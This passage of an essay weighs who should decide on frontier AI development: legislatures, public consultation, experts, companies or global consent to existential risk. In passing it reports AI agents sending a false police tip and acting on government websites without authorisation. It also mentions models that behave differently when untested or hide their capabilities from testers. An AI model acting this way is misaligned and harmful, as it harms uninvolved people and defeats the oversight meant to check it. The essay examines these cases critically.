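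Himmelreich argues that the demand for participation has weak grounds. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse judgements, so something must justify it. As Maas and Moreno Inglés explain his argument in *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024), the justification could be coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI creates none of these by itself. For example, a court that uses an algorithm could already coerce people without it, and the algorithm's effects are really effects of the court.

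Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because hospitals, banks and courts now use it and nobody in a modern society can opt out. They acknowledge that this isn't the usual meaning of coercion. But electricity would also coerce people by this standard, and the all-subjected principle would lose most of what distinguishes it from the all-affected one. Wielinga and Buijsman make the better reply that social networks and search engines could not exist on their present scale without their algorithms, so it makes little sense to attribute the effects to an older institution. It makes equally little sense to attribute the dangers of a new frontier model to one.

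Himmelreich also considers new forms of participation redundant because they overlap with existing government. Wielinga and Buijsman respond that laws such as the AI Act leave gaps, and that legislators may have neglected some of the people a law affects. But they concede that if a democratically legitimate law explicitly permits or forbids something, no further democratic decision is needed in principle. This suggests that the case for new forms of participation is strongest where legislatures have done nothing, and would weaken if they acted.

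His next objection is that participation takes time, money and freedom to organize, which disadvantaged people have less of. The people who turn up are therefore likely to be better off, and this "taints the democratic process". Wielinga and Buijsman share the worry. They cite the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who compares some invitations to participate to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. They suggest paying people and asking them to help govern AI systems rather than design them, because design takes more work. Where people are too ill to take part, officials would have to learn about their needs in other ways. Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everybody. They consider the effort worthwhile if those groups gain real power, including the power to refuse a system. These measures would reduce the unfairness,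 but voting is still much easier for a busy person than attending a series of meetings.

Himmelreich also argues that democratizing AI is morally myopic, which leads to oversights and creates new moral problems. For example, users consulted about a chatbot might care about its manners and forget the workers who labelled its training data. Wielinga and Buijsman answer his other four objections but not this one. One possible answer is that elected legislatures are short-sighted too, especially about foreigners and future generations. If so, the objection is a reason for checks on both legislatures and bodies that consult the public. This answer doesn't settle whether lay people can judge such matters well.

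Finally, Himmelreich denies that participation is the right response to the injustices that prompt people to demand it. If a hiring algorithm discriminates against women, a more democratic process might not stop it. Wielinga and Buijsman think that giving oppressed groups effective representation would probably help. They accept that there may be better remedies, but maintain that people deserve a voice whatever the result. Himmelreich seems right about the remedy, because a woman rejected by an algorithm needs an enforceable law against discrimination more than a seat at a meeting. She may still have a claim to be heard about how employers use such systems.

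*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accepts that democratization may have drawbacks. Himmelreich himself concludes that countries should make their executive and administrative bodies more democratic, and that the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how". His position therefore depends heavily on what legislatures and agencies do.

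### What Congress is offering

In early December 2026, members of the US Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Two Republican representatives announced its first version in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. That version would have required large developers to publish or report information about their models and submit to independent audits. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it aimed to replace differing state rules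 with uniform national ones. Trahan has since revised the bill.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

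Under all three proposals, officials would make the main decisions, so most citizens would influence those decisions only through elections. Disclosure under the FRONTIER Act could give people more information about a model, which is the informing rung of Arnstein's ladder. The SAFE AI Act would let people bring a claim against the developer, but only after they had been harmed. A new regulator would also ordinarily have to publish proposed rules and invite comments before making them final, as a 1946 law requires of American agencies. That requirement doesn't usually apply to decisions about a single licence. Under the MONITOR Act, the public might therefore be able to comment on the tests that models must pass, but not on whether a particular model has passed them.

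Congress has been slow to turn public concern into law. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reported in June that Democratic legislators had introduced a series of AI bills under pressure from worried voters. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the difficulty to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, while the danger Amodei described in September was six to twelve months away.

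Companies also have better access to legislators than most voters do. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases even harder to prevent legally. Still, the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals that followed were stronger than the FRONTIER Act, so the company's draft did not stop legislators from proposing stronger rules.

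### Three governments ask for comments

The most direct evidence against relying on governments concerns what they do with public comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia, chosen because they are in different regions and had published the comments they received. For each country, it examines how officials announced the consultation, what background material they provided, who replied, and whether the government showed that it had used the replies.

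The US agency consulted on AI models whose weights anyone can download, Colombia's science ministry on a plan for adopting AI ethically, and Australia's industry department on responsible AI in general. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. That is about one submission per million people in the United States and Colombia, and about 19 per million in Australia. The table shows who sent them, though for Australia it covers only the 447 submissions the government made public.

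| Respondents | United States | Australia | Colombia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
| Companies and private sector | 30 (9%) | 106 (24%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities and research bodies | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) | 42 (58%) |
| Charities and civil society | 17 (5%) | 65 (15%) | 3 (4%) |
| Trade associations | 9 (3%) | 30 (7%) | Not listed separately |
| Government | 0 | 5 (1%) | 8 (11%) |
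| Other | 4 (1%) | 14 (3%) | 1 (1%) |

The columns are not fully comparable, because Colombia's form asked individuals which sector they worked in. A professor writing privately could count as academia there and as an individual in the United States. Aaronson and Moreno describe the American respondents as insiders. This is plausible, because the subject was technical and officials publicized it mainly through speeches at think tanks and an official notice. But nearly three-quarters of the respondents were individuals, and a third of those were anonymous.

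Officials made it hard for ordinary people to respond. The American notice contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia allowed just over a week, released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened, and did not attach it to the call for comments. Australia did better, allowing two months and holding a virtual town hall with 345 participants, as well as 11 smaller roundtables. The Australian consultation coincided with an official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have encouraged people to respond.

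Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policies in response to the comments. Six days before the US comment period closed, the head of the agency said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns". The agency's final report mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had influenced the report. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the plan identified no such changes.

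Australia's record is more mixed than their conclusion suggests. Its government published a response that matched public concerns to planned measures. After submissions called for specialized oversight, it also set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards, which worked until September 2024. The government did respond, though modestly and in a way that gave more influence to experts than to the public.

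The study shows only that governments documented no influence from the comments, which may still have had some. It also covers just three consultations, none of them about a binding rule. In American rulemaking, courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored significant comments, so officials have more reason to read them. Defenders of elected government can add that voters' main power is to remove governments, which these consultations did not test. But voters choose a government based on taxes, health care and many other issues besides AI, and a voter who wants a different policy on open models has few other ways to say so. Aaronson and Moreno recommend that governments advertise consultations widely, provide simpler materials, hold regular online town halls and explain how they used the replies. Himmelreich could welcome these changes, since they would make existing agencies more democratic.

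### People without a vote

Elections leave out foreigners, however much a decision affects them. Valentini, an Italian citizen, was living in Britain in 2016 and could not vote in the Brexit referendum or in that year's American presidential election. Her exclusion from the British vote troubled her more, even though she thought the American result mattered more to her life. She reasoned that she could leave Britain, but that nobody could escape the effects of a US presidency.

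She gives two reasons. First, Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote in the referendum, whereas an American election open to everyone it affects would be unworkable in the present system of states, and a country cannot wrong people by failing to do something impossible. Second, EU residents had moved to Britain on the understanding that EU membership protected their rights, and the referendum threatened to change those terms without giving them a vote.

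Feasibility is the best argument for keeping American decisions on AI with American voters, but it justifies only denying foreigners a vote. The United States could still invite comments from abroad or require its regulator to assess harm to foreigners. Australia's government responded to a suggestion from Salesforce, an American company, so a foreign submission can have some effect, at least when a large business sends it. Valentini's point about changed terms might also give some foreigners a stronger claim than others. If a Kenyan hospital came to depend on an American model with the US government's encouragement, and the government then suddenly cut off access, the hospital's patients would have good reason to object.

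The all-subjected principle doesn't neatly exclude foreigners. American law forbids everyone in the world to steal on American territory, and Valentini observes that this command applies to her wherever she lives. Taken literally, the principle would give billions of people a say in American law. Its defenders can limit it to people who live under most of a state's laws, but then they need a further reason, such as solidarity or feasibility.

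Supporters of leaving these decisions to elected governments can also answer that foreigners have governments of their own. Peru can regulate how companies use AI in Peru, and the European Union applies its AI Act to foreign developers that sell there. This works for products, which a country can keep out, but Peru cannot block the risk from a model that a company trains in California. It would have to negotiate with the US government, by treaty or in a forum such as the United Nations dialogue on AI. Peruvian voters would then have a say through their own government if it had any bargaining power, but people who cannot vote out their governments would not.

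## The case for leaving it to experts, developers and users' own choices

Engineers, safety researchers and their employers already make most decisions about the training, release and behaviour of AI systems, and users decide whether to adopt them. Some people think this arrangement is roughly right. They may support elections and some regulation, but see little reason to involve the wider public in a company's decisions.

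### Knowledge, speed and secrecy

Whether a model is safe to release depends partly on technical evidence. Suppose testers find that a new model behaves worse when nothing suggests it is being tested. Judging how serious this is requires knowing how they set up the test, how often such results are flukes, and whether more training would fix the problem. Most people don't have time to learn this, and they sensibly leave similar questions about aircraft and medicines to specialists.

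Specialists can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but how much risk to accept for faster medical research is a question of values, on which they have no special authority. They also disagree among themselves, as Amodei and Lifland do about a pause. How well lay people judge such trade-offs after hearing the evidence is a separate, empirical question.

Some decisions can't wait for a public debate. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). If OpenAI had needed to convene a citizens' panel first, the rollout would have continued while the panel met. This is a good reason to let a company stop a rollout on its own, but a weaker reason to let it launch on its own, because a launch can usually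 wait. A developer might reply that a less careful rival would overtake it while it waited. That is a real danger, but a rule binding both companies would address it better than letting each decide for itself.

Secrecy can also be necessary, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks would help criminals do the same. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a 2026 order that sets up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access 30 days before a planned release. Under this order, both government officials and company staff see the sensitive material. Secrecy justifies keeping the group of decision-makers small, but the group can include people who answer to voters. Legislators can also debate in public what should happen when a model fails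 a secret test.

### Who pays for a mistake

If a company releases a harmful model, it may lose customers and face lawsuits, and its executives may lose their jobs. A citizen who recommended the release on a public panel would face none of these consequences. Defenders of developers conclude that the people held accountable for a decision should make it, because they have more reason to be careful. The argument works well for ordinary faults, such as a coding assistant that deletes its customers' files.

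Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $50 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The average damage is $200 billion, four times the earnings. But the company can lose only its own value, so its average loss is $10 billion, and other people bear the remaining $190 billion. The company still expects to come out about $40 billion ahead.

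Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, makes a complaint similar to that of Rugaber and colleagues. He objects to frontier developers' unsafe decisions, "whose costs are borne by the American people". He wants strong legal liability, as well as regulation and an end to the race between companies. If the SAFE AI Act became law, it would impose some liability, which would give developers a better claim to be responsible for their decisions. Even then, a translator who lost her work because of a lawful release would have no one to sue.

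### Choosing by using

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the writer Andy Masley gives the best version of the argument that users already have a say. He contrasts two ideas of democracy. Pluralist democracy lets people with very different values share a government without forcing one way of life on everyone. Homogenizing democracy treats the majority's values as the true ones and imposes them on the rest. For example, in a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, a vote on every new building would probably stop the Muslims from building a mosque.

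Masley applies this to a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and a quarter don't care about. Most people with an opinion would ban it, but he thinks those who like it should be free to use it. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. Any of them can stop without having to win a vote, which is an advantage of individual choice over elections.

Masley also opposes putting a model's opinions to a vote. A model that matched the median American would give uncertain answers about evolution, and more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slave-holding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, though Masley concedes that some may be confusing him with Thomas Jefferson. These examples are good reasons not to let a majority decide a chatbot's answers. But Masley is happy with the present answers partly because they reflect values he shares with his "fellow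 coastal elite city dwellers". People who don't share those values have less reason to leave the answers to developers, especially when only a few companies make the leading models.

Users can also choose only among the products on sale. Someone can switch from Claude to ChatGPT, but switching doesn't let them decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI should train a stronger model. Large business customers have far more influence than individuals because they spend more.

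A more serious problem is that AI can harm people who never chose to use it. In October 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia and improperly interacted with government websites. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator, the SEC (Görgen, 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*). The police and the visa officials could not have protected themselves by choosing not to use the AI.

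Masley accepts that user choice has limits. He compares catastrophic risks from AI to a neighbour's access to nuclear weapons, which he thinks people should control democratically, and he would also allow unusual public intervention against extreme concentrations of power. His argument therefore applies to someone who wants a chatbot to help with letters, but not to a company that wants to train a model it considers dangerous.

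### Employees before outsiders

The boundary problem is another reason to give a company's own people more weight. Outsiders who want to join its research or sit on its internal oversight board are asking for little if they only want to comment, since companies already invite outsiders to test products before launch. If they want the same power as employees, they are asking for something like citizenship in the company and need a strong claim to it.

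Philosophers have suggested four grounds for claiming a say in a group's decisions: being affected by them, sharing solidarity with the group, being subject to its commands, and improving its decisions. Outsiders are often affected by a company's decisions, but they lack the employees' common culture and don't take the company's orders. They might improve its decisions, but the company can get that benefit by consulting them and letting its staff judge which suggestions to use. On this reasoning, the company may leave its employees in charge.

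A choice between commenting and full equality leaves out most of Arnstein's ladder. Outsiders could hold a third of the seats on an oversight board, or a veto over one kind of release, without becoming equal to employees in everything else.

Solidarity is also a weaker reason here than it was for states. Miller and Song value it because it helps people accept sacrifices for fellow citizens. When employees approve a risky release, most of the people who bear the risk are strangers to them. The employees' common culture may help them work together, but it may also lead them to overlook the same dangers.

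Employees have to obey their managers, which gives them a good claim to influence their hours, tasks and how managers treat them. It is much less clear why this should entitle an engineer to decide what happens to people outside the company. An engineer can also look for another employer, while a benefit claimant can't choose another welfare office.

Consultation is enough only if executives listen, and there is reason to doubt that they will. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observed in 2023 that many of the biggest technology companies had made mass layoffs in their "responsible AI" and ethics teams. Executives who ignore or lay off their own specialists probably won't pay more attention to outsiders.

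This leads to a proposal for workplace democracy, which would give employees real power over their managers through works councils, seats on the board as in Germany, or ownership of the company. An engineer who objected to a launch could then seek her colleagues' support and would depend less on her manager's goodwill. That would be an improvement, because employees often see problems long before outsiders do.

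However, employees may care more about their company's success than about its dangers. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, then under a non-profit's control, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him left. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, from the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its original commitments, and connects this with "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure.

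The episode shows that employees and investors together can overrule a board that has the legal right to decide. It isn't a clear case of employees choosing profit over safety, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal.

Supporters of workplace democracy acknowledge that employees might unanimously back a harmful product, and they doubt that companies would share power voluntarily. They therefore want elected governments to press companies to reform and to restrain companies whose employees choose badly. This combination is sensible, but it makes workplace democracy an addition to government control, and workplace democracy gives people outside the company no direct say.

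### Doubts about democracy and existential risk

*Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, by Porter and Gibbons, questions whether elected governments deserve this trust when humanity's survival is at stake. It starts from John Rawls's theory of justice, which imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes one vote for each person.

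Porter and Gibbons reply that people who didn't know their place in society would also care greatly about existential risk, which they define as the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to live by a sense of justice and pursue its ideas of a good life. Extinction would do this, and so would an irreversible worldwide tyranny. People in that position would want every earlier generation to have followed principles that kept such risks low, and democracy may not always be the best way to keep them low.

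Porter and Gibbons give three reasons for doubt. Studying politics takes time, and one vote rarely changes a result, so most voters remain ignorant. Voters also have little incentive to reason carefully, and in some partisan circles a person who changes her mind may lose friends. Politicians who want to be re-elected favour visible benefits now and leave the burdens to later generations. These problems are worse for existential risks because such risks are usually distant, unlikely and complicated. They mention misaligned AI as a risk that people can't properly understand without a good grasp of computer science and decision theory.

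Porter and Gibbons compare choosing a political system to betting on horses. A man must bet on several kinds of race before he has time to study the horses, and he sees a colt hobbling past with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in worse condition, but he has some reason to doubt that the colt will win every race. Porter and Gibbons recommend similar caution about democracy, and call their position "political experimentalism". On this view, justice would not require democracy in advance, and societies could try at least some non-democratic systems to learn which work best.

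Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know that democracy handles existential risk worse than the alternatives. They accept that other considerations might outweigh their argument, including Rawls's view that equal political liberty supports self-respect. They also don't show that AI companies would do better, and rival developers whose progress is only a few months apart have strong short-term incentives of their own.

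Their argument doesn't necessarily favour experts either. They define democracy roughly as equal and universal suffrage, so a system that replaced elections with sortition (choosing decision-makers by lot) would count as non-democratic. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, whom they cite on the faults of elections, has proposed such a system. An experimentalist might therefore try giving authority over AI to ordinary citizens chosen by lot.

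Experiments with control over AI would also be unusually dangerous. Nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system coped best, as Porter and Gibbons acknowledge, so the results would always be indirect. A non-democratic body with control of powerful AI might refuse to give it up, which could lead to the permanent tyranny that Porter and Gibbons want to avoid. A safer experiment would be to create an expert regulator that an elected legislature could abolish.

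Frontier AI doesn't fit their account of short-sighted politics very well, because the danger Amodei warned of in September could arrive well within most politicians' terms of office. If legislators fail to respond, a lack of understanding or industry pressure would explain it better than indifference to the distant future.

### Acting for humanity

Developers often say they act for the public, even when they don't consult it. OpenAI writes in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity, and Anthropic's founding documents commit it to "the long-term benefit of humanity". Both are public benefit corporations, which are legally required to balance their shareholders' interests against their stated missions and the interests of the people they affect.

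This form gives those people little control. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* notes that Delaware law, which governs both companies, sets no measurable standards for the public benefit. The companies must report on it every two years but needn't publish the report. Shareholders can in theory sue if the board neglects the mission. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, Nevada lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its purpose, but Delaware doesn't.

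Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore added bodies of their own. The table compares them, based on Stokel-Walker's account from November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body meant to protect the mission | Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns 26% of the company |
| Directors it can appoint and remove | Four of seven | All |
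| Main power outside that body | Founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the other three directors | The chief executive, or a substitute, decides whether a model is safe enough to release |
| Power to stop a release | Not clear from the company's share prospectus | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt one |

These bodies have more power than an advisory panel, but their independence is uncertain. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's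 board, which reduces this problem.

OpenAI would probably have a weaker structure without outside pressure. In December 2024 it proposed ending the non-profit's control of the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes the opposition, including a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. The non-profit eventually kept the power to appoint and remove directors, which a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms. A public official thus helped secure a safeguard that the company now presents as its own.

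A company can easily abandon oversight that it has only promised itself, as Google's experience shows. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of its AI lab DeepMind, spent two years helping set up an ethics board with nine independent members. He says in an interview quoted by Masley that the board collapsed within a week, after protests over a conservative member led others to resign. Google's parent company then lost interest in another plan, which would have legally required DeepMind to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions.

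The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), published on 19 November 2026. The paper finds that the companies have different structures but "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". Training and running AI is so expensive that they must keep attracting investors. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque's earlier summary, *Coming Soon* (2026), predicts that selling shares to the public will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but notes that a listing also gives campaigners new tools, such as shareholder activism and stricter disclosure rules.

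A comparison of three companies can't show what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done as ordinary corporations. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after it went public, so financial pressure doesn't always determine what a company does. But the delay is poor evidence that the trust works, since a chief executive can delay training without one. Lévesque's more limited conclusion, that structure alone doesn't make a company keep its promises, seems right.

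Investors have the opposite worry. *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (Fried, 2026) argues that "mission" directors control both companies and may sacrifice profits without answering to shareholders. Fried compares them to the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whom its owner, Unilever, could not remove, and calls that experiment a spectacular failure. Fried describes the directors' legal powers, while Lévesque describes the companies' conduct, so both could be right if the directors, whom the public doesn't choose, rarely use their powers.

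### Companies policing each other

VandeHei and Allen say the leading companies are building a "national self-governing structure" for AI. Its safety rules come from the September accord with the White House, officially called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

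In December the six signatories agreed on deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of that month, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

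Görgen objects that the accord names no public authority to receive reports or punish violations. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves other questions open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

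The companies are also making plans to share the money from AI. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and Elon Musk has promised every American child a share in SpaceX. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, probably with Congress's approval. VandeHei and Allen ask who gets to define the public good under such plans. In Seger and colleagues' terms, these plans would democratize the benefits of AI, but would not give recipients influence over what the companies build.

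About two weeks after Trump praised the companies for policing themselves, the government limited this self-regulation. Anthropic had disclosed the false police tip and the improper use of government websites, and the White House's AI task force responded by telling companies to report such incidents and remedy any harm, a process it called "not optional". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

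## The case that a risk to everyone needs everyone's consent

A company can correct the record after a false police tip and compensate whoever was harmed, but if a catastrophe killed everyone, there would be nobody to compensate and no court or electorate to hold the company responsible. Some critics of AI development therefore think that a hearing, or a vote for a legislature, is too little for a danger this great. They base their view of who may endanger whom on medicine, where doctors need a patient's agreement before exposing that patient to a serious risk.

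This view applies to fewer decisions than the all-affected principle, but it demands much more where it applies, because a refusal would stop the project. It also rests partly on fairness. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory of a 2025 petition against superintelligence argues that building it without a global consensus would spread the risks to everyone, but not the gains.

### The taxi and the bridge

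The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives the fullest version of the argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a family in a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether OpenAI should release GPT-5.

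Häggström acknowledges that the cases differ in three ways. The chance of a crash is known, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might endanger eight billion people instead of four. The driver also asked permission, which AI developers have not done. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen the case for restraint, but the second is debatable, since a larger benefit can justify a larger risk.

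The driver's suggestion is objectionable both because it is a terrible bet and because most of the lives at stake are other people's. Suppose one passenger had stopped breathing and the five minutes would probably save her. Jumping might then be reasonable, but the driver should still ask the others. The argument from consent depends on this version of the story, because AI companies don't believe they are making a terrible bet.

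OpenAI released GPT-5 that August without any such disaster. This doesn't refute Häggström, since a reckless driver who arrives safely has still gambled with his passengers' lives. Häggström's historical precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and thought it very unlikely. Their report still called further work "highly desirable", which shows that some doubt remained. The report is dated 1946, so it doesn't show that the people in charge had read it before the test, but they did go ahead without asking the rest of the world.

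### An acceptable chance of killing everyone

Nobody can insist on zero risk. Häggström points out that crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. He wouldn't object to a model's release because it had a 10<sup>-30</sup> probability of ending civilization. But there must be a limit to acceptable risk somewhere above that number.

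Even a one-in-a-million chance that a model kills all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He takes the figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to multiply very small probabilities by enormous losses. Including 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people would raise the expected deaths to ten billion, but Häggström considers this an impractical distraction because the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

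The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. According to Häggström, Aaronson would accept that risk because many other things threaten humanity and advanced AI might save it from them.

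Häggström doesn't state his own limit, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double digits in percentage terms. Dario Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25% in a 2023 interview, at least five times Aaronson's limit. Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he doubts that their tests can show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation that may arise in use, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from the testers.

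Aaronson treats the most risk a person would accept from AI as a matter of personal judgement. People's limits surely differ, but only the limits of those who run the companies affect what happens, which raises the question of consent. If several companies could each build a dangerous model, the one most tolerant of risk would set the level of risk for everybody.

### How the risk accumulates

Aaronson's 2% figure applies to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because OpenAI could then take a 2% risk on GPT-5 and another 2% risk on GPT-6, while its rivals did the same with their own models.

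If each release has a 2% chance of causing extinction and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. The cumulative chance of extinction first exceeds 50% at the 35th release.

| Releases | Chance of catastrophe at 2% each | Chance of catastrophe at 0.1% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 2.0% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 3.4% |
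| 100 | 86.7% | 9.5% |

To keep the total for 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

The total depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the danger depends mainly on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods produce models that stay obedient as they grow more capable, each safe release is some evidence that the next similar one will be safe too, and the total rises more slowly. But a fixed 2% could be too low for later, more capable models. The table is best read as a reason to set one limit for the whole industry, which no single company can do.

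Companies often say that if they don't build a dangerous system, someone else will. Häggström lists this among the likely explanations for the race, along with each company's belief that it would be a safer winner than its rivals. He argues that these explanations don't excuse the behaviour, which he compares to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by acting selfishly but both would do better by cooperating. Still, the companies have a point that one company's restraint wouldn't protect people from the others. A passenger can get out of a reckless taxi, but everyone on Earth is exposed to the risks that every AI company takes.

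### Eight billion vetoes

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson identified the main difficulty with extending medical consent to large engineering projects. A patient who refuses an operation stops only her own, but if everyone affected by a bridge, a vaccine factory or an AI model could refuse it in the same way, any one of them could stop it for all. If one person in a million refused a frontier model, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Häggström accepts that such a rule would halt the technological progress that has created so much wealth.

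Hansson wrote that anything weaker than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and he thought it wrong to call that informed consent. So the choice is between stopping nearly everything and exposing some people to risk without their agreement. Hansson also objected that consent comes too late, because people are asked to accept or reject a finished proposal when they might have wanted to help devise a different one.

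Martin Smith notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024) that many philosophers believe people have a right not to be put at risk of harm, but that attempts to define this right face well-known puzzles. The basic puzzle, according to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, is that society would be impossible if the chance of killing someone were enough to forbid driving. A natural solution is to require consent only for serious risks. The article considers giving each right a probability limit, below which the right doesn't apply.

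A limit of this kind would exempt cars and bridges but cover a 2% chance of extinction. It makes the demand for consent far less extreme, though anyone could still veto the projects it covers. Someone would also have to estimate the probability, and estimates of the risk from AI range from negligible to nearly certain. A company that believed its model was harmless would conclude that it didn't need anyone's consent.

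### Consent to changing the climate

Häggström thinks the closest comparison in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. Once someone has sprayed sulphates into the upper atmosphere, nobody can opt out of the result. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines, researchers should "ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of the people their work affects. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examines three things that could count as consent in such a case.

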